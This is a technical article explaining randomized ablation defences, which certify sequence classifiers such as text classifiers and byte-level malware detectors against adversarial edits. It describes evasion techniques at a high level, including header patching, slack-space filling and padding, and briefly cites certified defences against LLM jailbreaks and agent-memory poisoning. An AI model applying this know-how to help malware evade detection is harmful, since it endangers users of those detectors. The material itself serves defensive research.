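# Randomized ablation defences for sequence classifiers

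## How voting over partly hidden inputs limits an attacker

A randomized ablation defence protects a classifier, a program that gives each input one of a fixed set of labels, against an attacker who alters the input to change its label. The defence removes most of the input at random and has the classifier label what remains. It repeats this with new random choices and returns the label with the most votes. If the attacker has altered only a small part of the input, most of the partial copies contain none of the alteration. The attacker can change at most as many votes as there are copies that contain some of it. Researchers developed the method on images, but its main uses now are text and program files, which a malware detector labels harmful or harmless.

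### Surviving attacks and having a proof

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, give examples from a program that sorts sentences into positive and negative. It correctly labelled "A worthwhile way to spend two hours" positive. The label flipped to negative when a zero replaced the letter o in "worthwhile", and also when "expend" replaced "spend".

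The problem is older than modern neural networks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces early cases to 1988 and, for spam filters, to 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to generate adversarial inputs against neural networks. The problem also affects commercial products, and researchers have found a single, universal attack against the malware detector Cylance.

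Most proposed defences are supported by experiments in which few of the known attacks succeed. Somebody then designs an attack for that particular defence. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, report that attackers defeated six of the nine defence papers accepted at one large machine learning conference in 2018 months before the conference opened, and thirteen more defences soon after. Experiments can't rule out new attacks because, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, a failed attack shows only that this attack found nothing.

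A certificate is a proof, for one particular input, that no change of a stated kind and size alters the label. It therefore also covers attacks within those limits that nobody has invented yet. Huang and colleagues' proof holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the model and its source of randomness. If the method fails to certify an input, a successful attack on it may or may not exist.

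A certificate does not show that the label is correct. A classifier that labelled every file harmless, whatever its contents, would have a perfect certificate for every file. The guarantee also covers only changes of the stated kind, up to the stated size, so its usefulness depends heavily on which changes the designer chooses to cover.

Formal methods can produce certificates by analysing the neural network itself, but they require too much computation on large networks. Voting avoids this problem because the proof is about the voting procedure and requires almost no assumptions about the network that produces the votes.

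### The vote

The base classifier is an ordinary model that labels one partly hidden copy of the input at a time. The smoothed classifier is the whole defended system, which makes the copies, collects the base classifier's labels and returns the most common one. A label's vote share is the fraction of copies that receive it.

Ablation means removing part of an input before classification, by either masking or deletion. Masking replaces each removed element with a "no information" symbol, which preserves the input's length and the positions of the remaining elements. Deletion drops the elements and closes the gaps, which shortens the input.

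Zeng and colleagues illustrate masking with the sentence "I truly like this movie", which an attacker has made from "I really like the movie" by changing two words. Each masked copy keeps three of the five words. The classifier labels the copy that keeps "I", "like" and "movie" positive, and the copy that keeps "I", "truly" and "this" negative. Of five copies, it labels three positive, one negative and one neutral, so the smoothed classifier correctly returns positive with 60% of the vote. This example doesn't show whether that result could have been guaranteed beforehand.

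### Ten tokens, three kept

A token is one symbol of the sequence, such as a word or a byte. If a message has ten tokens and each copy keeps three and masks the other seven, there are 120 ways to choose which three to keep. That is few enough for the base classifier to label every copy.

The attacker now overwrites one token, say the fourth. Each copy that keeps the fourth position also keeps two of the other nine, so there are 36 such copies. The other 84 mask the fourth position, so they are identical to the corresponding copies of the original message, and the base classifier gives them the same labels as before. At most 36 of the 120 votes, or 30%, can change. This fraction is the overlap probability, Δ, which is the chance that a random copy keeps at least one changed position.

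In the worst case all 36 of those votes belonged to the winning label and all of them go to a single rival. Suppose the message had 97 votes for "harmless" and 23 for "harmful". After the attack "harmless" still has at least 61 and "harmful" at most 59, so the label stands. Had the original count been 96 to 24, the attack could have produced a 60–60 tie. A label is safe, then, if its share exceeds 80%, which is half the votes plus the 30% that the attacker might take. (Where there are many labels and the losing votes are scattered among them, a smaller share can be enough.)

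Every position occurs in exactly 36 copies, so an attacker who replaces any one token, not just the fourth, can change at most 36 votes. This limit holds whichever replacement the attacker chooses.

If an attacker changes two tokens, only 56 of the 120 copies avoid both, and the other 64 (53%) contain at least one. Even a unanimous vote for "harmless" could then become 64 to 56 against it, so majority voting cannot certify any input against two changes, however good the base classifier is. The certified radius of an input is the largest number of changes that its certificate covers. In this set-up, it is one if the winner has more than 80% of the votes and zero otherwise.

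Keeping fewer tokens would let the proof cover more changes. If each copy kept a single token, two changes would affect only two copies in ten, and a unanimous vote would survive up to four changes. But the base classifier would then have to classify a message from one token, and its votes would seldom be unanimous. Every defence of this type has to make this trade-off when setting how many tokens to keep.

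The count also overstates the attacker's influence, because it treats every copy containing a changed word as lost. In the film example, two of the five words are changed and each copy keeps three, so nine of the ten possible copies contain a changed word. That rules out a certificate, but the vote was still correct. Zeng and colleagues observe that a copy containing only some of the altered words often does not fool the base classifier. A defence can therefore withstand some attacks that its certificate does not cover.

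Inputs of realistic size have too many copies to label them all, so the defender labels a random sample, often thousands. The defender then uses a cautious estimate of the vote share so that the certificate holds with a stated high probability. If the sampled votes do not establish a winner, the smoothed classifier abstains, returning no label.

Each certificate applies to a single input, but published results describe whole test sets. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it both labels correctly and certifies for a stated attack size, so wrong answers do not count, however confident they are. Suppose a classifier mislabels two of five test inputs and labels the other three correctly, with certified radii of one, two and three changes. Its clean accuracy is 60%. Its certified accuracy is 60%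 against one change, 40% against two and 20% against three, so a certified accuracy is meaningless without an attack size.

### From added noise to missing pixels

The first smoothed classifiers hid nothing. They added random noise to every pixel of an image and took the majority label over many noisy versions. Lecuyer and colleagues had proved a guarantee for this scheme, under the name PixelDP, and Cohen and colleagues then found the tightest one possible for normally distributed noise. The reasoning resembles the ten-token count. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the noisy versions of the original and of the altered image are mostly the same images, so the votes cannot differ by much. When the winner has a vote share *p* above one half, the label holds for every change of Euclidean length below

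σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 90%, that comes to about 0.64.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% against changes of length up to 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. No other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet pictures at the time. Length is an awkward measure for some attacks, though. A change of length 0.5 can shift one pixel by half its brightness range, or many pixels by much less. An attacker who flips eight pixels from black to white in one colour channel makes a change of length 2.8, and certified accuracy at length 3 was only 12%.

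Dropping pixels makes more sense than blurring them when an attacker can change a few pixels by any amount. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on images with a random selection of pixels missing. Accuracy fell surprisingly little with 90% of the pixels gone, by about 4 percentage points on German traffic signs and 13 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They then attacked the networks by altering up to 3% of the pixels. When they averaged over ten random versions of each image and rejected images with very uncertain outputs, accuracy under attack came close to ordinary accuracy at high drop rates. But they did not prove that the defence was robust, so their result was no more certain than those of the defences that had been broken the year before.

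Levine and Feizi (2019) proved this in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, using the counting argument above for inputs of any size. On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, they kept 45 random pixels per copy. Clean accuracy was 96.7%, and for more than half of the test images the correct label was guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to survive any change to eight pixels. At least one of the eight changed pixels appears in about 38% of such copies, so each of those labels needed about 88% of the vote to be sure of keeping a majority. When they kept only five pixels, clean accuracy fell to 32%.

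Levine and Feizi also encoded missing pixels with a value that no real colour could match, rather than with black, because a black pixel is itself information about a digit. A method that Lee and colleagues published at about the same time replaced missing pixels with random values, so the base classifier could not distinguish them from genuine ones. Its median certified radius on MNIST was four pixels, against eight for Levine and Feizi's method. The comparison suggests that much of the benefit comes from explicitly marking which pixels are missing.

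### Bytes and words

Hiding parts of the input is an alternative to adding noise for images, but it is closer to a necessity for program files and text, because there is no sensible way to add a small number to a symbol. Huang and colleagues give the example of a file fragment with the byte values 78, 74, 2D and 00 (in base-16 notation) and a noise vector that begins with −0.09 and 0.07. The sum is not a sequence of bytes. Rounding to whole numbers would not help, since neighbouring values need not have similar meanings. In the machine code of ordinary PCs, for example, 74 can stand for "jump if equal" and 75 for "jump if not equal". Words have the same problem. A language model stores each word of its vocabulary under a number, but words with consecutive numbers may be unrelated.

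Removal requires none of this arithmetic. Deletion needs no new symbol, and masking needs only one, which widely used language models such as BERT already have because they were originally trained largely to guess masked words.

The attacker is easiest to picture in malware detection, because people who write malicious programs have every reason to disguise them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which puts input lengths on the order of millions of bytes, cuts each file into pieces and takes a vote over them. Huang and colleagues instead delete bytes at random. Applied to MalConv, a well-known detector that works on raw bytes, their defence had a certified accuracy of 91% against any 128 single-byte insertions, deletions or substitutions. This is a strong result against an attacker who must keep edits to a minimum,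 but it guarantees nothing against one who can append several kilobytes of padding to a file. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) continues work on the problem.

For text, Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the items in a news collection against any change to five words, and more than half of a set of short film-review sentences against any change to two words. Earlier certified defences for text covered only synonym swaps and required the defender to know in advance which synonyms the attacker would use. Masking removes that requirement because once a word is hidden, it does not matter whether the attacker replaced it with a synonym, a misspelling or gibberish.

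One way to use noise on text is to add it to the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words internally. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) object in *AdaptDel* that the resulting certificates apply to those numbers and typically fail to cover insertions and deletions of any size. They instead delete words at random, at a rate that depends on the length of the text.

Later work applies the same argument to other systems that take in text. *RobustMask* (2025) uses random masking to protect document rankings. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) hides parts of a user's request to a chatbot but leaves the operator's fixed instructions intact. *SMSR* (2026) applies the argument to entries that an AI agent retrieves from its memory.

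## Choosing which changes to a sequence the guarantee must cover

Before choosing how to remove content, the designer has to decide which changes the attacker may make. This is fairly easy for images, because those in a collection usually share one size, pixel values are numbers, and overwriting one pixel leaves the others in place. It is harder for text and program files, which vary in length and use symbols with no meaningful numeric order. A single insertion also moves everything after it.

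### What one inserted byte does

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, used text collections whose average lengths range from 38 words for short news items to 385 for longer articles. Program files vary far more in length. Gibert, Le and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, used Windows programs of a few hundred bytes to one megabyte, after excluding larger ones to save computing time. Many detectors need an input of fixed length, so Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DRSM*, follow the common practice of padding files shorter than 2 MB with zeros and cutting longer ones to that length. An insertion near the front of a long file can therefore push original bytes past the cut, where the detector never reads them.

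The shift itself causes more trouble. These six bytes, which Huang and colleagues use as an example in *RS-Del*, come from a Windows program:

55 8B EC 83 EC 5C

With the byte 00 in front, they become:

00 55 8B EC 83 EC 5C

The first position held 55 and now holds 00, the second held 8B and now holds 55, and so on. All six original positions now hold a different value, although the attacker added only one byte. In a file of a million bytes, one insertion at the front could change nearly every position, except where neighbouring bytes are equal, as in a run of zeros.

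Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. It is undefined for the example, because the lengths are six and seven. If the attacker also drops the final 5C, the lengths match again and the Hamming distance is six, the largest possible. Edit distance (or Levenshtein distance) is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. It is one for the insertion alone and two for the insertion and deletion together, which is much closer to what the attacker did. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the same problem arises without an attacker, because typos and added or missing words insert and delete tokens, which Hamming distance does not cover.

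The direction of a change also matters when an attacker can insert elements. A defender sees only the received file, which may have been altered, and wants to know that the original would have received the same label. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) note in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that the certificate must then cover the reverse of the attacker's change. If the attacker can only insert, the certificate for the received file has to cover deletions. Direction makes no difference for substitutions alone, or for insertions, deletions and substitutions together, because the reverse of each allowed change is also allowed.

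### From one patch to arbitrary edits

A Windows program begins with headers that describe the file, followed by sections of code and data. Unused gaps often separate the sections, and extra bytes may follow the last one. A careless change can stop the program from running, so people who disguise malware favour places where the exact contents do not matter.

The narrowest attack worth covering is a single patch, in which the attacker overwrites one contiguous stretch of the file. The attacker chooses the patch's position and contents, but the file keeps its length and nothing moves. One example is an attack that rewrites part of the old DOS header, most of which modern Windows ignores.

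Other attacks need several patches. Some fill slack space, the gaps that a compiler leaves between sections, and others change separate header fields such as section names and the checksum. The designer then has to limit the number of patches as well as their total size. Suppose a defence cuts the file into 512-byte chunks and the base classifier labels each chunk separately. A single 1,000-byte patch touches at most three chunks, but ten 100-byte patches can touch twenty if each straddles a different boundary.

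An appending attack, which researchers usually call padding, adds bytes to the end of a file and leaves the original bytes in place. The attacker chooses how many bytes to add and what they contain, but not where they go. Malware authors have long hidden code and data at the end of files. When a defence votes over chunks, the attacker mostly adds new votes and can change at most one existing vote, from the chunk where the original file ended.

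Inserting content inside the file is harder to cover, because everything after it moves. An attacker may insert bytes between the headers and the first section, in an enlarged section, or in a new section filled with material from harmless programs. Saha and colleagues let the attacker modify or add bytes in one contiguous portion of the file, and they consider an attack that extends the header to be fully within this definition. That is generous, because their proof counts how many chunks a stretch of a given size can touch, and the count is valid only if the rest of the file doesn't move. Gibert and colleagues deal with the problem by padding the headers and each section to a whole number of chunks, so that an insertion moves later sections without changing how they divide into chunks.

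Scattered substitutions can change elements anywhere in a sequence, up to a stated number, without changing its length. Word swaps in text are the obvious example. In programs, an attacker can rewrite instructions in place so that the bytes differ but the behaviour is the same. These changes can occur throughout the code, so a limit on contiguous stretches does not describe them well.

The most general option allows any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a stated number. It covers attacks that move code into a new section and fill the space it came from, if the total number of edits is small enough. It also closes a large gap in text defences. Huang and colleagues observe in *CERT-ED* that inserting a single word voids a certificate that covers only substitutions. In their example, an attack program inserted two words into a spam email. Their classifier certified the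 label "spam" against any three edits, so the guarantee covered this attack.

A guarantee that covers insertions and deletions as well as substitutions can have the same certified radius as one that covers only substitutions. This is true of the random deletion defence in *RS-Del*, because Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of edits, their bound on the vote share is lowest when every edit is a substitution.

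Researchers disagree about how general the guarantee should be. Huang and colleagues object that malware researchers do not widely assume a patch attacker and that many published attacks readily break a defence built for one. Gibert and colleagues reply, in effect, that real attackers put their content in specific places because indiscriminate changes break programs. Saha and colleagues sorted nine published manipulations, and their results give each side some support. Four manipulations alter one contiguous block, three alter several blocks, and two change code all over the file. A single-patch guarantee misses most of the nine, but a defence that handles several blocks and lets them grow could address seven.

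A more general guarantee may not be stronger, because the size of the changes it covers also matters. For example, a certificate against 128 arbitrary edits does not cover a 10,000-byte patch, and a certificate against one such patch does not cover two single-byte changes at opposite ends of a long file.

### How large a change to allow

The best argument for small edit budgets in malware detection comes from YARA, a widely used security tool that flags files by matching them against rules. Huang and colleagues ran one company's YARA rule set on a sample of programs and found that fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the rule matches. They infer that an attacker could evade most of the rules by editing fewer than 128 bytes, and their certificates cover edits of that size for some files. The inference is reasonable for rules that look for particular bytes. It is much weaker for neural networks,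 which may not rely on any single pattern that an attacker could erase.

Gibert and colleagues consider 128 bytes too few, because published attacks usually change thousands. Huang and colleagues' own measurements on 500 attacked files bear them out. Two attacks that alter headers changed a median of 17 and 58 bytes, but they almost never fooled even the undefended detector. The median was about 17 KB for an attack that moves code, 35 KB for one that fills slack space and 2.1 MB for one that appends sections from harmless programs. Even the smallest of these three is more than a hundred times the 128-byte budget. (Huang and colleagues set no limit on the number of edits in these tests, so the attacks may have changed more than they needed to.)

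Huang and colleagues defend edit distance as a rough measure of the attacker's effort because many attacks make small edits one after another, so more edits take longer. This is plausible for attacks that search for changes step by step, but it fails for padding, where copying in a megabyte takes little more effort than copying in a kilobyte. Huang and colleagues also accept that attacks that edit millions of bytes arguably fall outside what their guarantee is meant to cover.

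Because program sizes vary, Gibert and colleagues state patch sizes as a percentage of the file. Ten per cent is 100 KB in a one-megabyte program and 100 bytes in a one-kilobyte program. Saha and colleagues argue that altering 200 KB of a 2 MB malicious file is very challenging, which makes a guarantee against changes of that size worth having. Insertion is easier because the original content can stay intact. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who adds as much material as the file originally contains can win the vote.

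Certified radii are smaller for text than for program files, but larger relative to the input. The median radius in *CERT-ED* was two words for news items averaging 38 words and eight words for articles averaging 385, or roughly 5% and 2% of the average length. The median for program files in *RS-Del*, at the recommended setting, was 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file.

Two certificates with the same radius may also cover different numbers of inputs. On the short news items, masking and deletion both reached a median radius of two words. Huang and colleagues calculate that the median masking certificate, which allows only substitutions, covers about 1.8 trillion altered texts. The median deletion certificate covers at least 4.5 trillion, because it includes texts of other lengths.

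### What counts as one edit

The size of a guarantee also depends on the unit used to count edits. *CERT-ED* counts edits in words separated by spaces, even if the language model splits them into smaller pieces internally. Replacing one letter of "worthwhile" is one substitution, and so is replacing the whole word. Splitting it into "worth while" takes two edits, a substitution and an insertion.

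For programs, Huang and colleagues offer the option of counting edits in whole machine instructions instead of bytes. They find where each instruction begins and ends with a disassembler, a tool that translates machine code into readable instructions. The six bytes in the earlier example form three instructions: 55, 8B EC and 83 EC 5C. Replacing the last one can take three byte substitutions but counts as a single instruction edit. With this option, the random deletion also removes only whole instructions.

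Counting edits in instructions instead of bytes gives a larger guarantee for the same certified radius, because an instruction often has several bytes. With 99.5% of the units deleted, the median certified radius was 137 for both, and clean accuracy was almost the same, at 96.5% for bytes and 96.8% for instructions. However, the number of instruction edits depends on the disassembler. Instructions on ordinary PCs vary in length, so changing one byte can make the disassembler divide the following bytes differently, and that one byte edit may then count as several instruction edits.

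### When a small edit changes the right answer

All these measures count symbols without accounting for their meaning. Huang and colleagues point out that changing "likes" to either "loves" or "hates" is one substitution. If the task is to judge the writer's attitude, a certificate of radius one for the sentence with "likes" guarantees a wrong answer for the sentence with "hates". A larger radius can cover more such sentences, so increasing it can make the guarantee worse for this kind of task.

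How much this matters depends on the task. In the *CERT-ED* tests, film reviews and emails both averaged about 230 words, but the median certified radius was two words for judging the reviews and six for detecting spam. Clean accuracy also fell most on the film reviews. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment is more likely to depend on a single word such as "not", whereas a spam email presumably contains many signs that it is spam.

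A guarantee that covers only synonym swaps excludes changes that alter the meaning, such as replacing "likes" with "hates", but it also excludes misspellings and added words. Covering every possible edit would include those, along with sentences whose meaning has changed. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues concede that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

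Programs raise a similar difficulty, because the files within 128 edits of a malicious program include some that no longer run or no longer do harm. In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues see no problem in this, since covering too many files only makes the certificate stronger than necessary, and it is hard to specify which altered files still work the same way. That seems right for malicious files, because calling a broken piece of malware harmful does little damage. The argument is weaker for harmless files. If someone can turn a harmless program into a harmful one with 100 edits, a certificate covering 128 edits to the harmless program guarantees that the detector will miss the harmful one.

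Malware defenders have less use for certificates on harmless files, because an attacker gains a great deal by getting a malicious file labelled harmless and usually gains little from the opposite mistake. A defender can therefore seek large radii on files labelled harmful and accept small ones on the rest. Huang and colleagues make this possible with adjustable decision thresholds.

Once the designer has settled on an attack type, the choice of what to remove is much narrower:

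| Attack type | What the attacker controls | Typical manipulations | Suitable removal scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch | Position and contents of one stretch; length stays fixed | Rewriting part of a program's header | Keep one contiguous chunk at a time |
| Several patches | Positions and contents of a limited number of stretches | Filling slack space; changing separate header fields | Contiguous chunks, adding up the chunks that each patch can touch |
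| Content appended at the end | Amount and contents | Padding | Contiguous chunks |
| Content inserted inside | Position, amount and contents; later content moves | New or enlarged sections | Contiguous chunks, after aligning sections with chunk boundaries; random deletion for small insertions |
| Scattered substitutions | Any positions up to a limit; length stays fixed | Word swaps; rewriting instructions in place | Random masking or random deletion |
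| Arbitrary edits | Any insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a limit | Added or missing words; moved code, if the total is small | Random deletion |

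## Removing positions at random to cover scattered substitutions

Scattered substitutions can fall anywhere in the input, so the defender has no reason to guard one part more than another and keeps positions at random, each with the same chance. Levine and Feizi's theorem extends the ten-token count to inputs of any length.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose an input has *d* positions. Each copy keeps *k* of them and masks the rest, and every set of *k* positions is equally likely. If the attacker changes at most *r* positions, no label's vote share rises or falls by more than

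Δ = 1 − C(*d* − *r*, *k*) / C(*d*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For ten tokens, with three kept and one changed, this is 1 − 84/120, or 30%, as before.

For each set of *k* positions, the proof pairs the copy of the original input that keeps those positions with the copy of the altered input that keeps the same ones. If the set contains no changed position, the two copies are identical, because they have the same values in the kept positions and the same mask symbol everywhere else. The base classifier therefore gives both copies the same label.

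A set that avoids all *r* changed positions takes its *k* members from the other *d* − *r*. Of the C(*d*, *k*) possible sets, C(*d* − *r*, *k*) do this, so the pairs from the remaining sets make up a fraction Δ of the total. The defender doesn't know how the labels differ within those pairs, so the proof covers the worst case, in which a label that won every vote there before the attack wins none afterwards, or the reverse. Even then, the label's share changes by at most Δ. If the attacker changes fewer than *r* positions, more of the pairs are identical, so the limit still holds.

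The argument holds for any base classifier that gives identical copies the same label. It also requires every unchanged value to keep its position, so it covers substitutions but not insertions or deletions.

### Two conditions for a certificate

Let *p* be the winning label's vote share before the attack. Afterwards it is at least *p* − Δ, so the label certainly keeps a majority if

*p* > 0.5 + Δ.

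This condition allows for the possibility that every other vote goes to a single rival. If the defender also knows the runner-up's share, *s*, a more precise condition is available. The runner-up can rise to at most *s* + Δ while the winner falls to *p* − Δ, so the winner stays ahead if

*p* − *s* > 2Δ.

The factor of two is there because moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. With only two labels, the conditions are equivalent.

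For the handwritten digits, with 45 of 784 pixels kept and eight changed, Δ is 37.8%. The majority condition therefore requires 87.8% of the vote, and the other condition requires a lead of 75.6 percentage points. Suppose 80% of the copies of an image are labelled "4", 3% are labelled "9", and no other digit gets more than 3%. The majority condition fails, but the lead is 77 points, so the label is safe against any change to eight pixels.

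The required share then rises quickly, to 91.4% for nine changed pixels and 98.0% for eleven. For twelve, Δ exceeds one half, so even a unanimous vote cannot be certified.

Levine and Feizi used the majority condition in their experiments. The lead condition needs reliable estimates for all the labels at once, and guarding against an error in any of them widens the margins, especially when there are many labels. The extra information can still outweigh the wider margins. In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) estimated all the shares together and used the lead condition. Certified accuracy against five changed pixels rose from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet, which has a thousand labels.

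### Masking each position independently

Keeping a fixed number of positions is awkward when inputs vary in length. If every copy kept exactly 5,000 bytes, a one-megabyte program would lose 99.5% of its contents and a 5,000-byte program would lose nothing. The defender can instead mask each position with probability *q*, independently of the others. A copy then hides all *r* changed positions with probability *q*^*r*, and the overlap probability becomes

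Δ = 1 − *q*^*r*.

The rest of the proof is unchanged. The formula no longer includes the input length, so the same calculation applies to every file. The two versions give almost the same bound when they mask the same proportion. For the digits, masking each pixel with probability 739/784 would leave 45 pixels on average, and Δ for eight changes would be 37.7% instead of 37.8%.

Suppose each of the six bytes from the previous section, 55 8B EC 83 EC 5C, is masked with probability 0.8. If the attacker rewrites two of them, 64% of copies hide both changes, so Δ is 36% and the winning label needs 86% of the vote. But about 26% of copies mask all six bytes, and the base classifier must give every blank copy the same label, whatever the file contained. If that label is "harmless", a harmful file can get at most about 74% of the vote for "harmful", so it can never have a certificate against two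 changes. Keeping a fixed number of positions avoids blank copies, which makes it the better choice for very short inputs.

Long files almost never produce blank copies. In a program of a million bytes, masking with probability 0.995 leaves about 5,000 bytes per copy. If an attacker rewrites 100 bytes scattered through the file, 60.6% of copies contain none of them, and the winning class needs 89.4% of the vote to be certified. The largest radius that can be certified at this setting is 138 bytes, which requires at least 99.93% of the vote.

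Huang and colleagues derived a formula of the same form for substitutions when the defender deletes bytes instead of masking them. At the same rate of removal, their median certified radius was 137 bytes, one short of the maximum possible at that rate. Better training could therefore have raised the median by at most one byte, and any larger increase would have required removing more of each file.

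### Random values instead of masks

In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) kept each position's value with a fixed probability and otherwise replaced it with another possible value chosen at random. The scheme's weaker results on MNIST were not due to a weaker proof.

For a given vote share, this scheme actually has the better certificate. With masking, a copy that shows one of the attacker's values cannot have come from the original input, so the proof writes off all such copies. With random replacement, the same value could have appeared by chance in a copy of the original. The two sets of copies therefore overlap slightly more, and the proof can give the defender credit for that. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, proved that at equal vote shares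 and equal rates of removal, random replacement always certifies at least as many changes as independent masking. (The proof assumes that a position is at least as likely to keep its own value as to take any particular wrong one.)

The advantage shrinks as the number of possible values grows, and it is already small for bytes. If each position has 256 possible values and keeps its original value 10% of the time, certifying one change takes 60.0% of the vote with masking and 59.6% with random replacement. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the difference is negligible.

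In experiments on images, masking nevertheless gave much larger certificates, because the vote shares were not equal. The median certificate was twice as large on MNIST, and on ImageNet it was 16 pixels rather than one. The ImageNet figures understate the difference, because Lee and colleagues counted the three colour values of a pixel separately. Their median certificate covered a change to one colour value of one pixel, whereas Levine and Feizi's covered changes to all the colour values of 16 pixels. The MNIST comparison is less exact, since Lee and colleagues first reduced the digits to pure black and white. Sampling does not explain the difference, since the medians stayed the same when Levine and Feizi repeated their tests with the larger samples and stricter confidence level that Lee and colleagues had used.

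Jia and colleagues compared the methods in whole pixels, and included the older method of adding normally distributed noise. They picked the best noise level for each rival at each number of changed pixels but kept masking at a single setting, which should favour the rivals. Certified accuracy was as follows:

| Images and attack size | Added noise | Random replacement | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
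| CIFAR-10, one pixel | 11.8% | 18.8% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-10, five pixels | 0% | 0% | 61.0% |
| ImageNet, one pixel | 22.6% | 33.8% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet, five pixels | 0% | 7.0% | 58.6% |

Levine and Feizi attribute the difference to the amount of information in each copy. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values of eight bits each. They set both schemes so that a vote share of 59.6% certifies the prediction against a change to one value. Random replacement then keeps about 15,050 true values per copy, and masking keeps slightly fewer, 14,521. Every unmasked value is known to be real, so a masked copy carries 14,521 × 8 = 116,168 bits about the original. With random replacement, the true values are scattered among some 135,000 false ones and none is certain to be true, so the copy carries only about 50,590 bits.

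This calculation treats all possible pictures as equally likely, which is far from true of photographs, so the exact ratio means little. The explanation is still convincing, and it fits another of Levine and Feizi's results, that filling the missing pixels with an average grey worked almost as well as using a special symbol. Few real pixels have exactly that shade, so the network can still distinguish them from the missing ones.

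Masking may have less of an advantage with language models. Chen and colleagues tested masking and random replacement on safety detectors, which are language models instructed to recognise harmful requests. Each scheme had the larger average certified radius on two of the four models, and the biggest difference was about 0.3 tokens. They altered only 10% of the tokens, so most of each request reached the detector unchanged. A random word also tends to look out of place, which probably helps a language model to ignore it.

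### Whether the bound can be tightened

The proof assumes that the base classifier mislabels every copy containing a changed position, although it may label many of them correctly. A defender who knows only the vote share cannot assume fewer errors.

The ten-token message with 96 votes for "harmless" and 24 for "harmful" shows why. A base classifier could produce this count by answering "harmless" for all 36 copies that keep the original fourth token and for 60 of the 84 copies that mask it. Suppose it answers "harmful" for everything else, including any copy that shows a different fourth token. Once the attacker changes the fourth token, the vote is 60 to 60. No real network is likely to behave like this, but the original count does not rule it out, so no valid proof based on that count could certify the message.

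Jia and colleagues proved this in general for the winning label. Their certificate improves on Levine and Feizi's only by rounding. If there are 120 possible copies, every true vote share is a multiple of 1/120, so a defender who has established a share of at least 80.1% can round it up to 97/120, or 80.8%. For a digit with 45 pixels kept, there are more than 10⁷³ possible copies, so rounding makes practically no difference. Jia and colleagues found negligible differences between the two certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

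The "almost" in their title refers to a weaker guarantee, that a label stays among the top few. To push a label out of the top three, an attacker has to raise three rivals above it and split the captured votes among them. On ImageNet, with five pixels changed, the correct label was guaranteed to stay first for 60.8% of images and in the top three for 69.2%. A proof that uses only the vote shares could extend this kind of certificate by at most one pixel.

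A few months earlier, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, had written that randomized ablation trades tightness for speed and so provides looser guarantees. Jia and colleagues' proof shows that this is wrong if it refers to the bound itself. Other ways of randomizing the input can still do better on some data. Bojchevski and colleagues found one for data that are mostly zeros, such as a list recording which of thousands of words a document contains. Masking 80% of such a list hides most of the few ones, which carry most of the information. Their method instead often turns ones into zeros but rarely turns zeros into ones.

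In a test on a citation network, masking that kept 20% of the entries gave an average certified radius of 2.0. Erasing ones 80% of the time and switching zeros on 1% of the time raised the average to 12.7 against an attacker who only erases ones and to 4.9 against one who only adds them. These gains are large, but each figure covers only one direction of change. They would not carry over directly to program files and sentences, which, unlike the network data, are not mostly zeros.

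Bojchevski and colleagues also made random replacement practical. Lee and colleagues' method took about four days to compute the required vote share for one radius and one noise level on ImageNet. Bojchevski and colleagues noticed that only the positions where the two inputs differ affect the answer, and obtained the same certificates in 2.5 milliseconds. Masking did not need this speedup because its formula is only one line long.

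In the most recent result on tightness, Chen and colleagues treat certification as a packing problem, in which an imaginary opponent distributes the known vote share over the possible copies so that as little as possible survives the attack. With independent masking, there are only two groups of copies. Those that hide every changed position keep their votes, and the others lose them all. The opponent fills the second group first, and the loss is exactly 1 − *q*^*r*. A base classifier that gives each copy a single label restricts the opponent a little, because the vote on a copy cannot be split. This can tighten the bound, but the exact calculation can grow exponentially with the number of copies, and Chen and colleagues did not use it in their experiments.

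### What more information could add

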